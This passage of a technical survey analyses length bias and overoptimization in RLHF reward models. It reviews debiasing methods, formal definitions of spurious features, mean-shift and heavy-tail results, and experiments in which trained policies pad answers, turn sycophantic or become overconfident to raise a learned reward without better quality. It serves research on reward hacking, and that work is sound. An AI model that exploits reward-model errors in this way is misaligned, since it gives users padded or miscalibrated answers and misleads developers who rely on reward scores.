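A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. This is more permissive because preferred answers can still score higher when they are longer on average. To test sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used training pairs in which "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. This fell to 62.6% with the first version of the penalty and to 19.8% with the second. However, the user in these prompts suggests the correct answer, so agreeing was accurate. The test measures reliance on a phrase that is easy to add or delete, so it is weak evidence about a feature like length.

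In Wang and colleagues' length experiment, both versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. A stronger penalty also moved shorter answers up the reward model's ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, but we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the answers that moved down were padded or complete.

### Length, information and human preference

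If length can't vary on its own, one can try to measure the information it adds. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split an answer's quality into desirability and "information mass". Desirability covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. They measure information mass by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt), and they assume that quality depends on the sum of the two.

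In one experiment, GPT-4 did not reward length as such when judging answers. GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval instructions in different ways and was also used to compare the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating the ordinary answer three times in a row added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail had similar entropy to the ordinary ones and also lost. Detailed answers with more information won.

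Human raters compared some of the same answers. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers. The last column is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length from the judge's choices.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
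| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The uncorrected judge was much closer to the human raters than the corrected one. Human raters chose the answers in the last row two-thirds of the time, but the length-controlled score places those answers slightly below the ordinary ones. If human preference is the standard, this correction removed a large part of what the score was supposed to measure.

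Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Human raters preferred the answers in the same order, so the order alone isn't evidence of length bias, although the paper presents it as such. The reward models might still exaggerate the differences, but that can't be judged from the average scores because each model uses a different scale.

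More information isn't always better. On an AlpacaEval question about whether a tweet that calls someone an idiot is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one. A sum of desirability and information handles this badly because it gives information the same value for every prompt.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues compare each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word band. On the answers in the table, this brought GPT-4 and the human raters to within about one point of each other. Matching lengths is a good way to compare content, but it can't show whether an answer has the right length, because a 700-word answer to the capital question would be compared only with other answers of 600 to 800 words.

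We can't tell from the human win rates whether raters choose detailed answers for their content or because they look impressive. Some people may simply enjoy longer answers. That taste is a bias if raters' choices are meant as evidence of accuracy or usefulness, but not if the reward should measure what people like. Tastes also differ between groups of annotators. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Findeis and colleagues that a rule selecting neutral answers over informative ones matches 58.0% of the relevant human labels in one preference dataset but only 40.8% in another.

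Much of the length that policies add in training seems to be unnecessary. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average answer of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward rescaled to discourage length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain the paper describes as comparable to or better than that of ordinary training. Because these lengths are averages, some prompts may still have received longer answers and others shorter ones.

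### Letting the prompt decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build this dependence into the reward model. They argue that users want a long answer to a request like "Explain to me like I'm five" but a direct one to a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), starts with a quality head and a length head, as ODIN does. But instead of discarding the length head after training, it adds a third head that reads only the prompt and sets how much length should count:

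$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $q$ and $\ell$ are the outputs of the quality and length heads, and $p(x)$ is the weight. Unlike a prompt-only term, the product $p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$ can differ between two answers to the same prompt, so the labels can train $p(x)$.

Bu and his co-authors trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT and then trained a policy with each. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with balancing the training data for length. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged each policy's answers better or worse than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, and the rest were ties.

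| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors, "length-neutral" pairs | Policy's answer length | Wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

ALBM was the only debiasing method that didn't lower accuracy. The two error columns are less informative than their names suggest, because Bu and colleagues split the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the prompt needed. The ordinary model's error rates suggest that "length-sensitive" pairs are those where the longer answer was preferred. If so, any model that favors length less will make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others, and ALBM's rates could come from a moderate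 preference for length on all prompts.

A better test of adaptation used four topics from a dataset of Reddit discussions: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy depended on which answer was lengthened. Across the topics, this dependence followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely for ALBM than for ODIN or the ordinary model. This supports the claim that ALBM adapts to the prompt, but the test covered only four topics, and the edits can't have changed length alone.

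The policy results are encouraging. ALBM's policy beat the ordinary one while giving shorter answers, so a judge's preference for longer answers can't explain its advantage. The evidence that ALBM beats ODIN is weaker, because ALBM's answers were longer than ODIN's. On the "length-neutral" prompts, wins exceeded losses by 8 points for both methods, so ALBM's whole advantage over ODIN came from the "length-sensitive" ones. Bu and colleagues also caution that the underlying problem didn't appear with every model and dataset they tried.

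ALBM learns $p(x)$ from the same preference labels it uses for everything else, so it can identify where annotators reward length but not where they are right to do so. For example, if annotators are easily impressed by long answers to legal questions, $p(x)$ will be high for those questions.

### Does the true reward depend on length?

Lamparth and colleagues propose a definition that refers to the true reward $R$ instead of the labels. They fix a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and call $\phi_i$ spurious if

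$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \mid x,\, (\phi_j(x,y))_{j \neq i}\big]$$

doesn't change when we also learn $\phi_i$. The average is over the audit distribution. In other words, once we know the prompt and the other features, length has nothing more to tell us about how good the answer really is.

Under this definition, length is spurious if it only impresses the judge, even if it predicts preferences well, because the labels depend on length but $R$ doesn't. The definition also conditions on the prompt, so it isn't confounded by hard questions that get long answers and low scores.

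Testing whether a feature helps to predict $R$ beyond the other features on the list doesn't separate length that carries content from length that accompanies quality. Suppose the list contains length, confidence and sycophancy. Longer answers about bicycles are better because they include more steps, while longer answers to the capital question are better because the strong model wrote them. Length helps to predict $R$ in both cases, so it doesn't count as spurious in either, although padding would improve neither answer. The result also depends on what else is on the list. If the developer adds correctness and completeness, length may count as spurious in both cases because it no longer adds information.

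Even if length is spurious once completeness is accounted for, a reward model that can't detect completeness may still need length as a stand-in, as in the earlier example with a noisy measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length is a mixed case, contributing directly through comprehensiveness and indirectly through things like hedging and sycophancy. Their definition generally counts it as relevant, but the corrections they study subtract a whole feature, not just its spurious part.

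The definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. Lamparth's paper gives the example of length and the number of exclamation marks. An answer's length limits how many exclamation marks it can contain, and a very short answer may leave no room for variation. A feature that can't vary once the others are fixed counts as spurious, however important it really is.

The main obstacle is that $R$ doesn't appear in preference data. Suppose annotators choose between two answers with probability

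$$\sigma(\Delta q + 0.5\,\Delta \ell)$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in all other qualities and $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length. If two answers are otherwise equally good and one is a unit longer, the longer one wins 62% of the time. Perhaps the true reward is $q + 0.5\,\ell$ and the annotators judge it accurately, or perhaps it is $q$ and they have a bias towards length. Both explanations give every possible pair the same probability, so no amount of data of this kind can decide between them. If the first is true, debiasing should leave the length term alone, and if the second is true, it should remove all of it.

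Lamparth and colleagues say that finer distinctions need stronger assumptions, such as interventions or "gold" labels from a trusted source. For the capital question, a developer can look up the answer. For the bicycle question, a developer could give people the instructions with or without the extra paragraphs and compare how many can replace the tube.

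## A fixed test set and a distribution that the policy creates

Suppose a developer knows how much length should count and has removed nearly all of the excess weight on length from a reward model. A fixed test set can measure the residual bias, meaning the reliance on this shortcut that remains after debiasing, but the effect of that bias depends on answers the policy hasn't written yet.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

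A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data the model later receives. The shift in HANS is fixed because its designers chose a distribution of sentence pairs, $D$, that differs from MNLI and stays the same whichever classifier they test.

In a performative shift, deploying the model changes the data, so the distribution depends on the model's parameters $\theta$ and is written $D(\theta)$. The term comes from "performative prediction" (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020). For example, if a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty and its users all take that road, the prediction becomes wrong. Classifiers can cause such shifts too, since spammers reword their messages once a filter catches them. Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution non-performative in this sense.

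An optimization shift is a performative shift in which training moves the data towards whatever the model scores highly. The policy-induced distribution arises this way. Performative shifts in general can go in any direction and may even make a model's predictions more accurate, but an optimization shift always raises the average score, and it does so as readily through the score's errors as through its correct parts.

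A reward model therefore has no single accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a distribution of answer pairs and notes that training applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy. Accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers may then be misleading.

### How far the policy moves

The formula for the optimal policy gives the size of the shift. Fix a prompt and describe each answer by a vector of features $\phi$, such as quality and length. Suppose that under the reference policy these features follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_{\text{ref}}$, and that the reward is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top\phi$. Multiplying the reference density by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives a density proportional to

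$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12(\phi-m)^\top\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(\phi-m) + \tfrac1\beta w^\top\phi\Big)$$

The reward adds only a linear term to the exponent, so the new distribution is also normal and has the same covariance. Its mean is at the peak, where the gradient $-\Sigma_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(\phi-m) + w/\beta$ is zero. Solving for $\phi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\phi] = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{ref}}\,w}{\beta}$$

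Halving $\beta$ doubles the movement of every feature. Because the movement depends on the covariance matrix, a feature with zero weight can also move if it correlates with one that has nonzero weight. The KL divergence of this policy from the reference policy is $w^\top\Sigma_{\text{ref}}w/(2\beta^2)$, so it quadruples when $\beta$ halves.

For one feature, the formula uses the correlation left after debiasing to predict how far the policy will move that feature. If length and reward have a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$ and the reward has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, average length moves by $\rho\sigma_r/\beta$ standard deviations. Fein and colleagues' linear probe left an average within-prompt correlation of only 0.035, but with $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a correlation of that size moves average length by 0.7 standard deviations.

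Best-of-$n$ is a milder case. The highest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-64 moves length by $2.34\rho$ standard deviations, or 0.08 in this example. Unlike the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, best-of-$n$ also limits how much more likely an answer can become. The answer has to turn up among the $n$ draws, so it can be at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

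### A residual length weight of 0.1

Take a reward model that developers have debiased well but not perfectly. Quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent under the reference policy, each with unit variance. The true reward is $q$, and the reward model computes

$$r = q + 0.1\,\ell$$

To test it, draw two answers from the reference policy and check whether $r$ ranks them in the same order as $q$. Write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$ for their differences in quality and length. The point $(\Delta q, \Delta\ell)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the rankings disagree only when it falls between the lines $\Delta q = 0$ and $\Delta q + 0.1\Delta\ell = 0$. These lines enclose two opposite wedges, each with an angle of $\arctan(0.1)$, or about 5.7 degrees. Pairwise accuracy is therefore

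$$1 - \frac{\arctan(0.1)}{\pi} \approx 96.8\%$$

The policy's behavior depends on $\beta$, which this number doesn't contain. By the mean-shift formula, length drifts by $0.1/\beta$, which is 0.1 standard deviations at $\beta = 1$, 0.4 at $\beta = 0.25$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Testing on the trained policy's own answers would give 96.8% again. Optimization has moved all the answers but left their covariance unchanged, so differences between pairs of answers from the same policy look the same as before. To detect the drift, a developer has to compare the new answers with the old ones.

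The drift does no harm by itself. At every value of $\beta$, quality rises by $1/\beta$, ten times as fast as length. A perfect reward would have raised quality only 0.5% more at the same KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reach the same conclusion for any reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Some of the optimization selects for noise, but the true reward still rises with the measured one.

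### When a small residual does harm

The example also predicts that quality rises by 10 standard deviations at $\beta = 0.1$, which is unrealistic for most tasks. Best-of-$n$ would need about $10^{23}$ draws to match that gain. Real quality often has a ceiling. For example, an answer to a factual question can't be better than correct.

Suppose instead that half of the reference policy's answers are right ($q = 1$) and half are wrong ($q = -1$), with everything else as before. A wrong answer would now have to be 20 standard deviations longer than a right one to score higher, so the reward model almost always ranks the right answer first, and its test accuracy is essentially 100%. As $\beta$ falls, average quality under the optimal policy, $\tanh(1/\beta)$, soon levels off near 1, while average length keeps increasing with $1/\beta$ at the same rate as before.

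Levelling off only wastes words unless length itself lowers the true reward. Let the true reward be $q - 0.1\ell^2$, with $\ell$ measured from the reference policy's average length, so that small deviations hardly matter and large ones matter a lot. The table shows changes from the reference policy.

| $\beta$ | Length drift | Quality gain, no ceiling | Quality gain, right or wrong | Right or wrong, minus cost of length |
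|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 50 | 1.00 | −1.50 |

In the last column, the true reward peaks near $\beta = 0.31$ and then falls as $\beta$ decreases, until the policy is worse than it was before training. Without the ceiling, the true reward would keep rising until $\beta$ fell to 0.002. So a weight of 0.1 can be harmless or seriously damaging, depending on how much real quality is left to gain.

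The example also assumes that the reward model makes the same small error at every length. The labels support this assumption only for the lengths that annotators compared. In a test set of 1,000 answers from the reference policy, about one is more than 3 standard deviations longer than average. The optimal policy produces about 23 such answers per thousand at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 977 at $\beta = 0.02$. If the reward model badly overrates very long answers, the test set has almost no answers that would reveal it. In Gao and colleagues' illustration of this kind of failure, a reward model learns that longer is better from data in which that is true, and the policy then makes answers so long that it is no longer true. They also report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

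Even a rare error can therefore matter a lot. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points while scoring all the others correctly and equally. The average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.000005 points. At $\beta = 1$ the optimized policy still rarely writes the bad answer, but at $\beta = 0.25$ the answer's odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and it makes up 99.8% of the policy's output. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, Fluri and colleagues show that a bound on a reward model's expected error can't in general guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one.

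### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors matters as well as their location. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy in the limit.

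When rewards have a heavy tail under the reference policy, a new policy can raise the average reward with little KL divergence by very rarely producing extreme answers. Suppose the reference policy exceeds a reward of 1,000 with probability $10^{-9}$, as it would if its tail shrank like $x^{-3}$. A new policy that does so with probability $10^{-3}$ raises the average reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If the tail shrank like $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 0.99. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed for the same gain goes to zero in the heavy-tailed case but not in the exponential one. In the heavy-tailed case, the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists.

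Light-tailed error gives a much better result. If the error $X$ and the true utility $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. The residual length weight in the first example satisfies these conditions, but the right-or-wrong example doesn't because its quality has an upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. With the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, they also scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model and searched for token sequences with high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03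 in average reward. This is mildly reassuring for those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Independence between the error and true utility is the less plausible assumption. In one counterexample, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, but it occurs only in answers of middling utility. Selecting for very high learned reward then favors middling answers, because only they can have a large error, and true utility falls back to average.

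### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization means optimizing the learned reward so far that the true reward falls. To measure it, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

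With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, and the first peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold score fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

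Every label in this experiment agreed with the gold model, so biased annotators can't explain the decline. Independent normal noise can't explain it either, because the curve would have kept rising. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. The models are old and a gold reward model is only a stand-in for people, but later work has found the same pattern in other settings.

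One of those settings is DPO and its relatives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4 and got half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. Adding a length correction changed the win rate available at a given KL divergence but did not relieve overoptimization and may have worsened it. GPT-4 may favor long answers, which would lower the corrected policies' win rates. Small models and models with a small KL budget also extrapolated more strongly on length, so a simple shortcut can dominate even when the policy stays close to its starting point.

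### Does test accuracy predict the policy?

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a proxy's validation loss predicts its gold score under optimization. Proxies with the same validation loss tended to get similar gold scores under best-of-1,000, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested the question more directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible gain in gold reward a policy achieved by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold standard.

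The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but policies trained with equally accurate proxies often performed quite differently. Optimizing against the proxies caused almost no decline in gold reward with one gold model, while nearly all of the proxies caused a decline with another, even at similar accuracy. For math prompts, the correlation was only 0.15 under PPO, compared with 0.61 under best-of-$n$.

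Building the test from the optimized model's own answers raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-$n$ from 0.75 to 0.64. This mixed result fits the earlier example, in which accuracy stayed at 96.8% on the new policy's answers. The quality of the tested answers mattered more. Under PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because a strongly optimized policy writes mostly good answers. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two also helped a little.

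Random label flips are a mild kind of error because they don't systematically favor long answers. The correlations might be lower for reward models that differ mainly in their shortcuts.

*RewardBench 2* compared real reward models on a wider scale. Across 113 of them, its benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven tasks. Every reward model scored the same candidate answers, which came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open instruction-tuned model.

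PPO gave a different picture. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models at $\beta = 0.05$ and measured average performance on nine tasks, where the untrained policy scored 54.1. (The best-of-16 column uses other tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
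| The same, but low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark did identify the bad reward models. The lowest-scoring one, which the researchers deliberately trained on flipped preferences, made the policy much worse. Among the nine in the first row, though, benchmark scores varied by 19 points while results after PPO varied by about one point, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark.

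The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results under best-of-16, but they hardly improved the policy in PPO. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a modest difference in lineage was enough for this to happen. Changing $\beta$ to 0.0325 did not close the gap. The experiment doesn't show why, and a shortcut like length is only one possible cause.

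Best-of-$n$ and PPO differ as the mean-shift formula would suggest. Best-of-16 picks from ordinary answers, which are close to the kind a benchmark contains, so a benchmark is a reasonable guide to it. PPO can move much further from those answers, and benchmark accuracy then helps a developer reject reward models but is much less useful for choosing among the rest. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test can certify that debiasing has succeeded.

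### What the KL penalty can hold back

The penalty is meant to prevent all this by keeping the policy near answers that the test covers, and for small divergences it does. If a feature is normally distributed under the reference policy, no policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can move its average by more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes this bound for rewards in a proof. At $K = 0.5$, average length, if normally distributed, can drift by at most one standard deviation, whatever is wrong with the reward model, but a type of answer that the reference policy produces once in a million times can reach a share of about 5%.

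At $K = 8$, roughly the divergence at $\beta = 0.25$ in the first example, length could drift by four standard deviations and the one-in-a-million answer could reach a probability of 63%. The penalty still works, but it permits policies that can't be judged well from a test on the reference policy's answers. As a rule of thumb, an answer with probability $p$ under the reference policy gets most of the new policy's probability once its excess reward divided by $\beta$ exceeds $\log(1/p)$. So whether the penalty is strong enough depends on the largest error at each level of rarity, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

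KL divergence also measures how unusual the policy's answers have become, not how they have changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase divergence without affecting any reward, while a tiny, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. In their experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score available at a given divergence and acted much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Early stopping is still useful if the developer knows when to stop, but knowing that requires measuring true reward on the policy's new answers.

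The reply also depends on the test covering the reference policy's answers. The penalty keeps the policy near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the benchmark's answers may come from twenty other models. The Llama-based reward models did poorly in PPO even with a penalty.

How much divergence a developer can afford depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gain in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support:

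$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the KL budget. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so a policy can do no better than find the best relevant answer among them. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$. Further divergence gains nothing and risks overoptimization.

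To test the dependence on $M$, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimized with best-of-$n$, up to $n = 8{,}192$, and with a direct approximation of the formula for $\pi^*$. For a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$), although $\log M$ fit nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.990$). Under the square-root law, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

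Their theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so the reward model's errors on different answers are unrelated. But a length bias is an error that many answers share. Moya and colleagues' experiment with noisy inputs showed that more data doesn't necessarily reduce this kind of error. When it doesn't, the error can grow if a developer raises the KL budget along with the amount of data.

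## Removing one bias and moving the policy to another

Correcting for length can also change features the developer didn't mean to change. For example, shorter answers might contain fewer hedges and so sound more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when reducing one bias moves the policy to another without improving true quality.

### Five outcomes of a correction

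They classify a correction by comparing two policies that are optimal at the same $\beta$, one for the original reward and one for the corrected reward. They check how average true reward changed and whether the average level of any shortcut other than the one the developer targeted changed.

| True reward | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with drift |
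| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Success with drift is easy to mistake for plain success, because quality really does improve and nobody may have measured the other shortcut.

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because they removed a part of the feature that was a real sign of quality. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying different fractions of the estimated bias. If subtracting some fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction at all, the developer was subtracting too much. If no fraction does, weakening the correction won't help.

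The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias (the audit answers). In one simulation, the reward model and reference policy stay the same while the average length of the audit answers changes. The reward includes a squared length term, so the slope of the best-fitting line depends on that length. When the audit answers have the same average length as the reference policy's, the estimated length weight is 1.0, and subtracting it lowers the true reward by 0.10. When the audit answers are on average 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the estimate is −1.4, and subtracting it raises the true reward by 0.14.

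### A three-feature example

Suppose quality $q$, length $\ell$ and confidence $c$ each have unit variance under the reference policy. Longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.3) and less confident (−0.4), and quality and confidence are uncorrelated. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model computes

$$r = q + 0.3\,\ell + 0.2\,c$$

By the mean-shift formula, optimization moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. For confidence at $\beta = 0.5$, the shift is $(0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.3)/0.5 = 0.16$ standard deviations. The table shows how all three features change when a developer removes the length term.

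| Reward | Held fixed | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2.18 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| Length term removed | $\beta$ | 2.00 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Length term removed | KL divergence | 2.20 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The drift in confidence more than doubles, even though the reward model gives confidence the same weight as before. Longer answers are less confident, so the reward for length had lowered confidence by $0.4 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.24$ standard deviations. In this example, the pressure towards confidence was there from the start and the length bias partly cancelled it, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as optimization pressure that moves from one feature to another.

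The effect on quality depends on whether the developer holds $\beta$ or the KL divergence fixed. At the same $\beta$, quality falls from 2.18 to 2.00, so the change is a harmful substitution, but at the same KL divergence, quality rises slightly to 2.20, so it is a success with drift.

The two comparisons give different results because removing the length term also reduces the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, from 1.12 to 1.02. The penalty for moving away from that policy stays the same, so the trained policy moves less, and its KL divergence drops from 2.52 to 2.08. The developer can restore the original divergence by multiplying the scores by 1.10 or lowering $\beta$ to 0.45.

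To separate scale from direction, write $\sigma_r$ for the standard deviation of the reward and $\rho_{rq}$ for its correlation with quality, both under the reference policy. The quality gain is $\rho_{rq}\sigma_r/\beta$ and the KL divergence is $K = \sigma_r^2/(2\beta^2)$, so

$$\text{quality gain} = \rho_{rq}\sqrt{2K}$$

At a fixed divergence, only the correlation between reward and quality matters. Removing the length term raises it from 0.970 to 0.981, so the corrected reward predicts quality slightly better.

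At a fixed $\beta$, even a perfect correction can look harmful. Suppose the reward model gives no weight to confidence and computes $q + 0.3\,\ell$. Removing the length term leaves the true reward, yet quality falls from 2.18 to 2.00, and average confidence rises from −0.24 to zero, its level under the reference policy. By the definitions above, this is a harmful substitution. That description can't be right, because the correction replaces a flawed reward with the true one.

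Lamparth and colleagues address the scale problem by defining a version of their correction that restores the original size of the scores. Removing a feature can also increase their size if that feature was cancelling others. In one of their examples, the mean squared score rises from 1.25 to 2. With the scale restored, the perfect correction would be reclassified as a success with drift. It would not be a plain success because the definition counts any change in another shortcut as drift, even a return to the reference level. It would be more sensible to count only movement away from the reference policy.

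Both comparisons may differ from a real training run. Many PPO implementations divide rewards by their spread in each batch, so the effective strength of the penalty changes during training.

Subtracting length from a finished score also differs from training a reward model without access to length. If the training pairs come from the reference policy, such a model would learn weights of about 1.09 on quality and 0.08 on confidence, because these features take over part of what length used to explain. Its policy would drift by 2.18 in quality and 0.16 in confidence, as with the original reward, but its drift in length would fall from 1.04 to 0.59. Fitting the labels preserves the reward's covariance with the remaining features, and the mean-shift formula depends only on those covariances. So in this example, subtracting length causes the substitution. In practice, it's hard to stop a reward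 model from inferring length from the text.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with $\beta = 0.02$ and a linear penalty that took $\lambda$ points off the reward for every 100 tokens. They used $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with $\lambda = 8$.

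| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the chance that the model states higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so at 0.5 its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change.

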